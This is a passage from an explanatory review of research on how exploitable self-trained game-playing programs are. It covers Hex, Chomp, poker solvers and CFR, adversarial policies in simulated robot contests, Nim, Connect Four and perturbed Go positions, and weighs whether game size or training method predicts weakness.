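The most systematic study of board size, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect their own two sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and rated the snapshots by playing them against each other. The ratings use Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A rating of zero is the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

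The training computation needed for near-perfect play rises about sevenfold with each step in board size. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, it grows by a factor of about 118,000, although training even the 9×9 player took less than three hours on one graphics card. On any board, a player with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two thirds of the games until it approaches perfect play. Jones looked for sudden jumps in performance as the board grew and found none. Neumann and Gros later found similar gains from computation in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

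These results measure playing strength. Elo ratings put players in a single order, so they would miss a blind spot like KataGo's unless one of the rated players happened to exploit it. The best networks also matched MoHex, which is stronger evidence because a perfect opponent punishes any losing mistake the network makes during a game. But the first player can always win at Hex, so when MoHex moves second, all its moves are losing until the network makes a mistake, and nothing steers it towards the moves most likely to confuse the network. Matching MoHex over 128 games therefore doesn't show whether a specialised opponent could find a line where the network goes wrong.

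Jones's method suggests a fairer test of exploitability, which no published experiment has run. Researchers could train victims to the same distance from perfect play on each board, then give each attacker the same fraction of its victim's computation. On boards where MoHex is perfect, they could also check whether an adversary had exploited a mistake or been given a winning position.

### When a larger board is easier

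In Chomp, a self-trained player can find the larger of two boards easier. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. The first player can always win. On a square board, they can do so by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answering each move in one with the same move in the other. Winning play is much harder to describe on boards such as 9×10.

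*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style players with an exact solver. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the players found a winning move every time one existed. On 9×10, they found one on only 60.9% of the turns when one existed, even though that board has about half as many possible positions as 10×10 (about 92,000 compared with 185,000). On 10×11, the figure was 47.4%. The square boards were tested less thoroughly, with one sample game each, compared with 60 games on each rectangular board.

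The player's first move was a mistake in all 60 games on both rectangular boards. Error rate doesn't directly measure exploitability, since many mistakes may never matter against a real opponent, but a perfect opponent would win every time after this one. If those games are typical, the player is as exploitable as possible. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to the training, the same kind of player made no mistakes in 60 games on 10×11, so the network could represent good play but hadn't learned it from self-play alone.

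In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) tried to vary the number of positions while holding other kinds of difficulty fixed. A language model wrote every weight of each network from the rules of the game, with no training, and the networks choose moves without search. Garrido Merchán checked every position and every possible reply on a 4×5 Connect Four board and a 4×4 Othello board, and found that the networks always achieved the best available result, so their exploitability is zero.

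The networks won more than 99% of games on the standard 7×6 board and about 87% on the standard 8×8 board against an opponent that moved at random. But they lost all 1,600 games, from both sides, against simple programs that looked three or four moves ahead, so their measured exploitability is the maximum possible.

This large difference can't be attributed to board size alone, because other things changed too. The small Connect Four game required three in a row instead of four. Both small-board networks also contained tables of corrections, for 751 positions in Connect Four and 2,537 in Othello, which the language model had produced by solving the whole game. Such a table isn't feasible for the standard boards. The players on the standard boards were also weak, so their losses are little evidence about superhuman programs.

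Garrido Merchán argues that the length of the plan a game requires predicts failure better than the game's size does. With the stronger side to move, the chess endgame of king and rook against a lone king has 175,168 positions, and king and queen against a lone king has 144,508. Small Connect Four has not many fewer, at 104,399, yet against strong defence the networks forced mate in only 0.57% of rook endgames and 9.13% of queen endgames. Winning can take up to 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. But these two networks had no table of corrections, and a complete table would have made them play perfectly, so part of the contrast with small Connect Four comes from how the networks were built.

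Card games can also be made larger by adding cards to the deck. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) tested Leduc poker with 3, 5, 10 and 20 ranks, which raised the number of situations the victim could face from about 50 to 5,531. (The count of 936 given earlier for the standard game includes both players' situations and treats suits as distinct.) The attacker in this study deletes some of the victim's legal options before the victim chooses, instead of playing cards, so the damage it does isn't exploitability.

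Kujur reports that the learned attack was 2.2 times as damaging as random deletion in the smallest game and 4.8 times as damaging in the largest. Nearly all of that increase came between 3 and 5 ranks, mainly because random deletion became about half as harmful. The victim's average loss under the learned attack grew much less than this ratio, rising by less than a fifth from 2.57 units per hand in the smallest game to 3.00 in the largest, with a peak of 3.19 at 10 ranks.

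## How exploitable are strong players of poker and other games with hidden information?

Go programs learn to win games against themselves, whereas the developers of most strong poker programs try to make them hard to exploit. Two-player limit hold'em is unusually useful to researchers because professionals play it seriously, yet a computer can measure a player's exploitability in it exactly. The lowest exploitability anyone had measured in the game fell from 135 mbb/h in 2011 to under 1 mbb/h in 2015, although the size of the game did not change.

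### Why poker programs aim for an equilibrium

A poker player who bets only with strong hands is easy to beat, because opponents can fold whenever that player bets. Good players therefore bluff, but a player who bluffs too often loses to opponents who call. An equilibrium strategy balances these choices so that no opponent can profit against it on average, provided the players take turns in each seat. It requires no information about the opponent, so it works against strangers and people who change how they play. Lisý and Bowling, who tested the leading programs in 2016, described approximating an equilibrium as the best-performing approach to poker.

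The standard algorithm is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself for many iterations. In every information set, it keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. For an action a, the update is

R(a) ← R(a) + p × (value of a − value of the current strategy).

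Here p is the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves lead to this information set. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the algorithm also learns about situations that the player currently avoids. This is why the regret is called "counterfactual". In the next iteration, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses all actions with equal probability.

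The earlier betting example shows how an update works. The bettor holds an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the opponent always holds a king. The pot is 2 chips and a bet is 1 chip. We assume the bettor always bets with an ace and a check leads straight to a showdown. In the first iteration, the bettor bluffs with half its queens and the opponent calls half the bets.

1. With the queen, bluffing is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 chips and checking is worth 0. The current strategy does each half the time, so it is worth 0.25.
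2. Bluffing did 0.25 better than the current strategy and checking did 0.25 worse. The bettor holds a queen half the time, so p is 0.5, and the totals become 0.125 for bluffing and −0.125 for checking.
3. Only bluffing has a positive total, so in the next iteration the bettor always bluffs.

The opponent also updates its totals. Calling was profitable in the first iteration, so in the second it always calls. A bluff then loses 1 chip, while checking loses nothing. This adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total for checking, raising it to 0.375, while the total for bluffing stays at 0.125. In the third iteration, the bettor bluffs with 0.125/0.5 = 25% of its queens.

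The strategies keep changing, but their averages over all iterations approach the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with a third of its queens and the opponent calls two thirds of the bets. At those rates, neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

### Exact results in limit hold'em

CFR stores a total for every action in every information set. Limit hold'em has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets, too many for the competition programs of 2010. Their developers solved a smaller model of the game, called an abstraction, that treats hands of similar strength as identical. The programs then used the model's strategy in the real game. CFR pushes exploitability towards zero within the model, but this doesn't guarantee low exploitability in the real game.

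Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The results ranged from 135 to 422 mbb/h. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

The competition results barely reflected these differences in exploitability. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, was exploitable for 300 mbb/h. Hyperborean lost to it by only 3 mbb/h but was less than half as exploitable, at 135 mbb/h. PULPO won a separate event that rewarded winning the most from the whole field, although a best response would win 399 mbb/h from it.

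Poker programs that beat professionals can still be highly exploitable. Polaris, from the University of Alberta, defeated a team of professionals at limit hold'em in 2008. Johanson and colleagues found that its five component strategies were each exploitable for between 227 and 264 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h), more than four times the win rate a professional aims for. They think an opponent would be unlikely to win that much without knowing the program's complete strategy.

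### When a finer model gives a worse strategy

A more detailed model of a game doesn't necessarily produce a less exploitable player. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) found cases in toy poker games where refining the model made the resulting strategy much more exploitable.

An invented game shows how a finer model can produce a more exploitable strategy. A player can choose Safe, which always pays 0, or Gamble, which pays 1 if the opponent replies with X and −5 if the opponent replies with Y. A coarse model contains only Safe and X, so its solution is Safe, which can't lose in the real game. A finer model adds Gamble but still leaves out Y. Its solution is Gamble, but a real opponent can reply with Y and win 5.

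Safe is still available in the finer model, but it is no longer the solution, because the solver has found a strategy that exploits the model's opponent, who is weaker than the real one. Something similar can happen in poker if a model gives one player more detailed information about the cards but gives the other only crude information.

In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found little sign of this problem. They tried four ways of grouping hands, and larger models gave less exploitable strategies in all four. The University of Alberta's competition programs also became steadily less exploitable over four years as their models grew. These experiments covered only the kinds of model that poker researchers were using, so the problem might still occur with different groupings or smaller models.

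But solving a model more precisely could make the player more exploitable. As CFR ran longer, a strategy's exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, while its exploitability in the model kept falling. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a program keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new cases.

They also found that solving a slightly altered game could make a strategy less exploitable in the real one. One of Polaris's strategies came from a version of poker that paid the winner 7% extra. In ordinary poker, it was exploitable for 227 mbb/h, compared with 235 for a strategy from a model of the same size with the correct payoffs. They suggest that the extra payoff may have hidden some of the errors that the model introduced.

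In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues nearly solved the full game of heads-up limit hold'em, instead of a smaller model of it, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Their strategy's exploitability is 0.986 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand), less than a hundredth of the lowest figure from 2010. They also proved that the dealer has a significant advantage.

The computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days, and compression reduced the storage it needed from 262 terabytes to about 11. It used CFR+, a variant that resets negative regret totals to zero. In the betting example, the total for checking would have started the second iteration at 0 instead of −0.125, so the bettor would have reduced its bluffing to 20% instead of 25%. The algorithm can therefore return sooner to an action that looked bad early on. This change doesn't improve the proven rate of convergence, but it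 makes the calculation much faster in practice.

### Lower bounds for no-limit programs

No-limit hold'em is far too large for the same approach. Programs of this period compressed its roughly 10¹⁶⁰ situations into a model with around 10¹⁴ by allowing only a few bet sizes and grouping similar hands. When an opponent made a bet that wasn't in the model, the program treated it as the most similar bet in the model.

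Lisý and Bowling tested several of these programs against local best response, an attacker that looks one action ahead. One of them, Slumbot, came second in the 2016 competition and lost only about 12 mbb/h to the winner. In the table, the attacker always checks or calls in any betting round where it can't use its listed moves.

| Attacker's moves | Betting rounds | Slumbot's measured loss (mbb/h) |
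|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 522 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 496 |
| Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | All four | 763 |
| Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | Last two | 3,763 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot, all-in | Last two | 4,020 |

When the attacker could choose from 56 bet sizes, making it wait until the last two rounds raised its winnings from 763 to 3,763 mbb/h. When it could only fold or call, waiting made no clear difference. Waiting partly corrects the method's tendency to bet too early, which can make an opponent fold before the pot has grown.

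The attacker also won slightly more with two bet sizes than with 56. Extra options never make an exact best response worse, because it doesn't have to use them, but they can lead to worse choices in a method that estimates each option's value poorly.

The highest of these five lower bounds, 4,020, is the most informative. It means that a best response would win at least five times as much from Slumbot as from a player who always folds. A researcher who had only the result of 522 might have wrongly concluded that Slumbot was less exploitable than that player.

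Timbers and colleagues later trained ISMCTS-BR, their learned exploiter, against a close reproduction of Slumbot. It won 1,259 mbb/h, using the same four moves as in the table's last row but in every round. That is more than local best response won without restrictions, but less than a third of what local best response won at its best, when it had a poker-specific rule about when to bet. ISMCTS-BR needed no such rule, but each of its experiments used roughly 128 specialised chips.

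Lisý and Bowling concluded with 97.5% confidence that every competition program they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h. Act1 was the least exploitable by their measure, though it had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

Unfamiliar bets weren't the main source of these losses, even though bet sizes account for most of no-limit hold'em's states. The attacker won 4,789 mbb/h from the 2014 version of Hyperborean using only bets in that program's model, and adding other bet sizes didn't raise the figure. Most of that loss therefore came from how the program grouped its cards.

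Lisý and Bowling's program with full card information had the opposite problem, since it lost heavily only to bets outside its own four moves. When they made it respond to an unfamiliar bet by mixing its responses to similar ones, it still lost 1,981 mbb/h. The designers of both programs had to leave out some detail to save memory, and each program was weak where its model lacked that detail.

Whether programs are more exploitable in no-limit hold'em than in limit hold'em depends on the baseline. The limit programs lost 135 to 422 mbb/h and the no-limit programs lost 3,000 or more, but players can also lose far more chips per hand in no-limit. A player who always calls can lose 1,163 mbb/h in limit hold'em and about 50,000 in no-limit. The limit programs lost 12% to 36% of that amount, while the best lower bound for Slumbot is only 8%. Compared with always folding, which loses 750 mbb/h in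 both games, the no-limit programs look far worse than the limit ones.

These no-limit figures are for programs from 2013 to 2016. DeepStack and Libratus, which later reached professional level or better, work out new strategies during play for the part of the game they are in. They may not share the weaknesses of a fixed strategy from a coarse model.

### Learned players in mid-sized games

Rudolph and colleagues provide exact results for games between toy poker and hold'em in complexity. Four of their five games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, two of each, played on a 3×3 board where players can't see each other's pieces. Under the ordinary rules, a player who tries to use an occupied cell can try again, while under the "abrupt" rules the turn ends. Switching to the abrupt rules roughly quadruples the number of information sets.

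The table shows the exploitability that three classical algorithms reached after 512 iterations. Unlike deep learning methods, these algorithms store a separate strategy for every information set. Discounted CFR gives less weight to regret from early iterations.

| Game | Information sets | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
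| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |

The two smaller games are almost the same size, but with ordinary CFR their exploitability differs by a factor of more than 20,000. Dark Hex is easy because the first player can force a win without randomising, while phantom tic-tac-toe requires players to choose moves with carefully balanced probabilities. Under the abrupt rules, neither side can force a win in Dark Hex either, so its exploitability rises.

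Changing the algorithm affected exploitability more than quadrupling the size of tic-tac-toe. In the abrupt version, discounted CFR's strategy was about 800 times less exploitable than fictitious play's. Discounted CFR's strategy was no more exploitable in the larger version than in the smaller one. Iterations take longer in a larger game, so equal numbers of iterations don't mean equal computation.

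Deep learning methods were much further from equilibrium. In Rudolph and colleagues' tests of their code, a self-play method called magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe after 10 million training steps, over 300 times the discounted CFR figure. But the game has almost 20 billion states, so the network trained on only a tiny fraction of them, while the classical algorithms cover all of them in every iteration. Early experiments suggested that the deep learning methods would keep improving with more training.

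Their results also depended heavily on one setting, which controls how strongly training rewards a player for staying unpredictable. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Even with the same settings, one method found an equilibrium of Dark Hex from some random starting points but not others.

*Beyond Reasoning* trained its Liar's Poker program, Solly, with the method behind DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program. In a small two-player version, where each player holds three digits between 1 and 3, the paper reports that Solly won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players and 44% of 1,000 hands against a trained exploiter. The exploiter gained about 0.12 units per hand, where 1 would mean winning every hand. The 100 hands against humans are too few to show whether the exploiter did better than the human players.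 A larger exploiter network did no better, but it used the same learning algorithm, so it could have missed the same weaknesses.

### Search when the cards are hidden

One common way for a program to search a game with hidden cards is to sample hands its opponent might hold, search each case as if all the cards were face up, and average the results. This is theoretically unsound because the search may choose different moves for situations that the player can't tell apart.

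*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) tested search in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states when the cards come into play. The champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. An attacker that Rubin trained specifically against ByteRL won 90.1% of games. The same kind of attacker won 61.9% against a searching program that sampled 16 possible worlds, and 69.3% against a version that sampled 64. The attacker's win rate was therefore 21 to 28 percentage points lower against the programs that searched.

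The version that considered more possible worlds was more exploitable, so more search didn't always mean more protection. Rubin's results also don't show how much of the drop came from search, because the searching program used a different network from ByteRL's, and Rubin doesn't report an attack on that network without search. The search budget in the attacks was also smaller than that of the version Rubin entered against ByteRL under competition conditions. All the attacks used a fixed set of 32 decks, and the searching programs knew their opponent's deck, so the figures cover only part of the game.

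Better guesses about hidden information can also make a program more exploitable. When Li and colleagues gave their computer-written search programs a model that inferred hidden information from the opponent's actions, exploitability rose from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. An opponent who knows how a program interprets bets can bet misleadingly. Unlike local best response, the program can't check its guesses against the opponent's real strategy.

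### Stratego

Stratego would be an important test because its game tree is larger than Go's. DeepNash reached expert human level in 2022. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented a program that combines self-play with search during the game, and they describe it as superhuman.

For the Stratego program DeepNash, Rudolph and colleagues list published results from approximate or head-to-head evaluations, not exact exploitability. ISMCTS-BR can't handle Stratego, because the game has too many possible arrangements of hidden pieces. An exploiter like Solly's, which learns from repeated games without listing the possible hidden situations, could in principle attack a Stratego program, but it would first need a way to win some games.

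Rudolph and colleagues tested DeepNash's learning method on the mid-sized games and found that it sometimes matched the simpler self-play methods but was usually more exploitable. Their networks were small and trained briefly, so this is only weak evidence about how exploitable DeepNash itself is.

### Size or training method?

Among these results, training method predicts exploitability better than game size does. The clearest case is limit hold'em, where exploitability fell by a factor of more than 100 with no change in the game's size. The improvement came from solving the full game instead of a simplified model of it, with a faster algorithm and far more computation. In phantom tic-tac-toe, changing only the algorithm made a similarly large difference.

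Results from the enlarged Leduc games suggest the same conclusion, although the attacker there deletes the victim's options, so the losses don't measure exploitability. Kujur found that the victim's loss grew by only about 9% as the game grew from 389 to 5,531 situations. In standard Leduc, a victim trained with simple Q-learning lost 3.50 units per hand under attack, while one that averaged its strategies over time lost 1.58.

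But size limits which methods developers can use. CFR could cover every information set in limit hold'em because the totals it stores for them fitted on a large cluster's disks. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁴⁷ times as many information sets, so developers of no-limit players had to simplify the game or use a network that generalises from a small sample of it. Exploitability could therefore rise with size even if size made no direct difference between players trained by the same method to the same standard.

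Kujur's family of Leduc games could help separate these effects. Even the largest is small enough for exact calculation, so researchers could solve every version fully and also train players on simplified models that keep the same fraction of the information sets. If exploitability rose with deck size only for the players trained on simplified models, simplification would be the cause.

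## What have attacks on players of chess, Nim and simulated contests shown?

Before the attack on KataGo, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) claimed that players are easier to exploit in larger games. The claim was about simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks and block each other's path. Later work on other games supports it in some cases, but trained players also do badly in some very small games.

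### Simulated robots

You Shall Not Pass is a contest between two humanoid robots that start face to face. The runner wins if it crosses a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. Another team had trained both robots through self-play against older versions of each other. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner. The new blocker's training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

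The original blocker won 47% of contests, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed value. The masked runner did worse against the original blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary in 99% of contests. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

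The adversary's odd appearance doesn't fully explain its success. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of contests. A random opponent also made the activity in the runner's network almost as unusual as the adversary did. The runner could cope with most strange opponents, but not with the particular postures the adversary had found.

The evidence on size comes from simulated sumo wrestling, which Gleave and colleagues tested with two kinds of robot body. A humanoid opponent's joint positions are described by 24 numbers, and a four-legged "Ant" opponent's by 15. The adversaries won much less often in the Ant version. Gleave and colleagues concluded that a victim becomes more vulnerable as the adversary controls more of what the victim observes.

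But the two versions differ in more than those nine numbers. A sumo player loses by falling over, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple. Results also varied widely between victims with the same body. One of the three humanoid wrestlers fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle an adversary that knelt in the centre. The adversaries trained against the other two won only 62% and 45% of contests, less than ordinary opponents did.

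Gleave and colleagues don't compare their victims with people, so these results say little directly about superhuman players.

### Adding meaningless messages

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) came closer to changing only the size of a game. In Simple Push, two players move around a flat area with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target and tries to get near it. The aggressor doesn't know which it is, but scores by staying close to the target and keeping the defender away.

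The attack that had worked on the robots failed in this game. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send the other a symbol from a fixed set. The symbols had no effect on movement or scoring, so a perfect player would ignore them. Adversaries could exploit the victims when the set had 50 or 100 symbols, but not when it had 10.

This is better evidence for the claim about size than the sumo comparison is, because the contest stayed the same. But training became slower and less stable as the number of symbols grew, so the victims in the larger versions may have been less well trained. The extra inputs were also irrelevant to winning, unlike the extra points on a larger Go board.

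Even with the number of symbols fixed at 50, the aggressor, which has less information, was easier to exploit than the defender. After training for as long as its victim, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much as the ordinary defender had. An adversary playing the aggressor needed about 20 million training steps just to match the ordinary aggressor, compared with its victim's 25 million. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this is because the aggressor has to work out the target from the defender's movements, so a defender can mislead it.

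### Training against many opponents

Czempin and Gleave also tested whether training against a varied group of opponents, a simple form of population-based training, makes a player harder to exploit. The opponents' networks were identical except for their random starting weights, and training alternated between improving the main player and the opponents.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outscore players trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps, though some of the five victims were much harder to exploit than others. Adversaries needed almost twice as many steps when the victim had trained against 80 opponents.

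The population-trained player is harder to exploit in absolute terms but much easier relative to the training needed to produce it. Each of its 80 opponents trained for as long as it did, so the total was 81 × 25 million, or about 2 billion steps. The adversary trained for under 30 million steps, which is at most 1.5% of that total, compared with up to 60% for the self-play victims.

The protection in Laser Tag also didn't last. Adversaries that continued training up to 50 million steps beat the population-trained players on average, while their average results against the self-play victims got worse over time. Czempin and Gleave think training an adversary against a self-play victim may be less stable. If so, the late results partly reflect the difficulty of training the adversaries.

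In Simple Push, training against two opponents protected a player as well as training against 16. An adversary had to train for at least as long as this victim to do better than an ordinary opponent, and even with twice as much training it didn't do much better. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents a player needs depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many states. Simple Push has only a few strategies, and Laser Tag allows more variation. Two games are too few to settle the question, but if Czempin and Gleave are right, a huge game with few sensible strategies could be easier to defend than a small game with many.

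### Chess

The chess program that Timbers and colleagues failed to exploit in their early experiments was far from superhuman. With search, it could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, at skill level 5 but no higher. Its network alone couldn't beat level 0, the weakest setting. In three separate runs, the exploiter failed against all but an early version of the program.

The same method succeeded against a much better Go program, whose network won every game against two established programs without any search. So in this study, the attack worked in Go, the larger game, but not in chess, even though the Go program was the stronger player. We'd expect this if larger games made players more exploitable, but it could also be because the exploiter won at Go through the way computers score dead stones, which has no equivalent in chess.

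The exploiter may also have failed in chess because it lacked early wins to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suggested first training its network to predict the results of games the victim plays against itself. The exploiter could then at least estimate which positions were good before it had won a game.

No one appears to have published an adversary trained to beat full-strength Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. This is weak evidence that the two engines are robust, because it isn't clear that anyone has made an effort in chess comparable to the main attack on KataGo, which took over 2,000 GPU-days. If someone has tried and failed, they may not have published the result.

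Some evidence suggests that strong chess programs misjudge particular positions. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe chess positions in which Leela Chess Zero has trouble finding the winning move. They attribute this to parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. But an opponent may not be able to force a program into a position it misjudges. Zhou and Riis turned to Nim, a much simpler game, for clearer evidence that networks struggle with parity.

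### Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short rule gives perfect play. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing when every column has an even number of ones. Otherwise, at least one move makes the count in every column even, and any such move wins.

For example, suppose there are five heaps with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters.

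| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last counts are odd. Taking the whole heap of nine makes the counts 0, 2, 2 and 4, all even, so this move wins.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim boards of increasing size. The players were proficient only on boards with fewer than ten heaps, although one might have expected them to handle 50 or more. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

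These are small games by the standards of this field. If the heaps start with 1, 3, 5, ... counters, a board with k heaps has 2ᵏ × k! possible positions. Ten heaps give about 3.7 billion positions, less than a thousandth as many as Connect Four, which AlphaZero-style programs can learn to play very well.

Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty of learning parity. Suppose a network has to tell whether a random row of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. If a single digit is hidden, the rest of the row provides no information about the answer, so the network has no useful rough rule to start from and refine. It would have one in Go or chess, where part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead.

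Self-play makes this worse because both sides play badly early in training, so the winner often isn't the player who had the better position. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that a network learning to compute parity does no better than guessing if even a modest share of the answers in its training data are wrong. On large Nim boards, the value head can then do no better than chance, so it can't guide the search until the end of the game is within the search's reach. The search therefore finds no better moves for the policy head to imitate, and the cycle of improvement breaks down.

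Testing whether a Nim player is exploitable doesn't require training an adversary, because a program can play perfectly by following the known rule. That program wins whenever its opponent makes a mistake, so a player that can't tell good moves from bad ones on a large board will lose almost every game to it. These players aren't superhuman, since anyone who knows the rule can beat them, but they show that a game with a modest number of positions can still be hard for a self-trained network.

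Nim and Chomp are impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. AlphaZero-style players did better on some larger Chomp boards than on smaller ones. Every position in an impartial game is provably equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, so parity may cause trouble in many of these games. Adding heaps makes Nim harder to learn, but the form of the rule for good play matters more than the number of positions when comparing Nim with Connect Four.

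### Connect Four

Search can hide a network's mistakes. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero-style programs on solved games, where they could compare the network's evaluations with the correct results. In noughts and crosses, the program played perfectly, but its value head was badly wrong in about 4% of all legal positions. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training.

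Connect Four has too many positions to check in this way. Grupen and colleagues instead made a trained program play against itself 100,000 times, always choosing the move it ranked lowest. This took it into parts of the game that its search would normally neglect. They found 52,768 different endgame positions in which the value head made a large error. The average error was equivalent to giving a certain win only a 23% chance.

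The same method found 10,241 such positions in noughts and crosses on a 4×4 board. Both counts are totals rather than rates, so they don't show that errors are more common in Connect Four. The Connect Four program also trained for about four times as many games.

An opponent may not be able to exploit these errors, because the program had to play terribly to reach the positions, and near the end of a game a short search can often find the result without relying on the value head. Grupen and colleagues also cut the average squared error in the Connect Four positions by 45% when they made the program sometimes choose moves using its value head and added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions to its training.

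Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, tested an opponent designed to reach unfamiliar positions in real games. They trained two Connect Four players to copy a perfect solver. One copied its moves from games in which both sides played perfectly, and the other copied its replies to an opponent rewarded for exploring new positions.

The learned player always moved first, so with perfect play it would have won every game. Its opponent, an approximate best response, used the solver to track which side was winning. While losing, the opponent chose randomly among inferior moves that didn't lose immediately, to lead the learned player into positions it hadn't seen. Once the learned player made a mistake that gave away the win, the opponent switched to perfect play.

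The table shows how often each learned player won. For comparison, it includes opponents that followed the solver with varying amounts of randomness.

| Opponent | Copied perfect games | Copied replies to an exploring opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, least random | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
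| Solver, most random | 54% | 97% |

The first player had such poor judgement that even an unspecialised opponent could stop it winning. The second player was much better, but won only 21% of games against the approximate best response. Even if it had drawn all the other games, its average score would have been 0.79 below the value of the game, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The two players learned the same game from the same solver, so the size of the game can't explain the difference between them. The difference probably comes from the positions in their training data. Perfect play reaches only a small part of the possible positions in Connect Four, and an opponent can reach a position outside that part by playing a bad move.

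The same thing happened in much smaller games. In noughts and crosses, copying perfect games left the player exploitable, while learning from an exploring opponent removed almost all of the weakness. Viano and colleagues also used a two-player race on a 3×3 grid, a game with just 72 positions. A player that reproduced every expert move in its training data could still be exploitable, depending on how the program represented the positions. A good representation let it apply what it had learned to positions it hadn't seen.

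These players were far from superhuman, and the attack on the Connect Four player relied on a perfect solver, which nobody has for chess or full-size Go. Still, the results show that a player can be exploitable even in a tiny game if its training data omits the positions an opponent would choose.

### Adding stones in Go and NoGo

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes by Go programs by editing positions instead of playing games. They added one or two stones that shouldn't matter to positions from real games, usually deep inside territory that one side already controlled. They counted an attack as successful if the program judged the original position correctly but made a serious mistake in the altered one.

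They used a strong version of KataGo, with 800 simulations (visits) per move, as an examiner to decide whether a stone mattered. A stone was "meaningless" if playing it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. The examiner could make the same errors as the target, so they also made it consider the best move from the original position. Three amateur players then checked a sample of 100 successful attacks. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the rest after more thought.

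The table gives results for KataGo in 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. Each figure is the share of games with at least one position where the attack succeeded. An attack succeeded if KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was wrong by at least 50 percentage points, or if its chosen move reduced that chance by at least that much.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Wrong estimate | Losing move |
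|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

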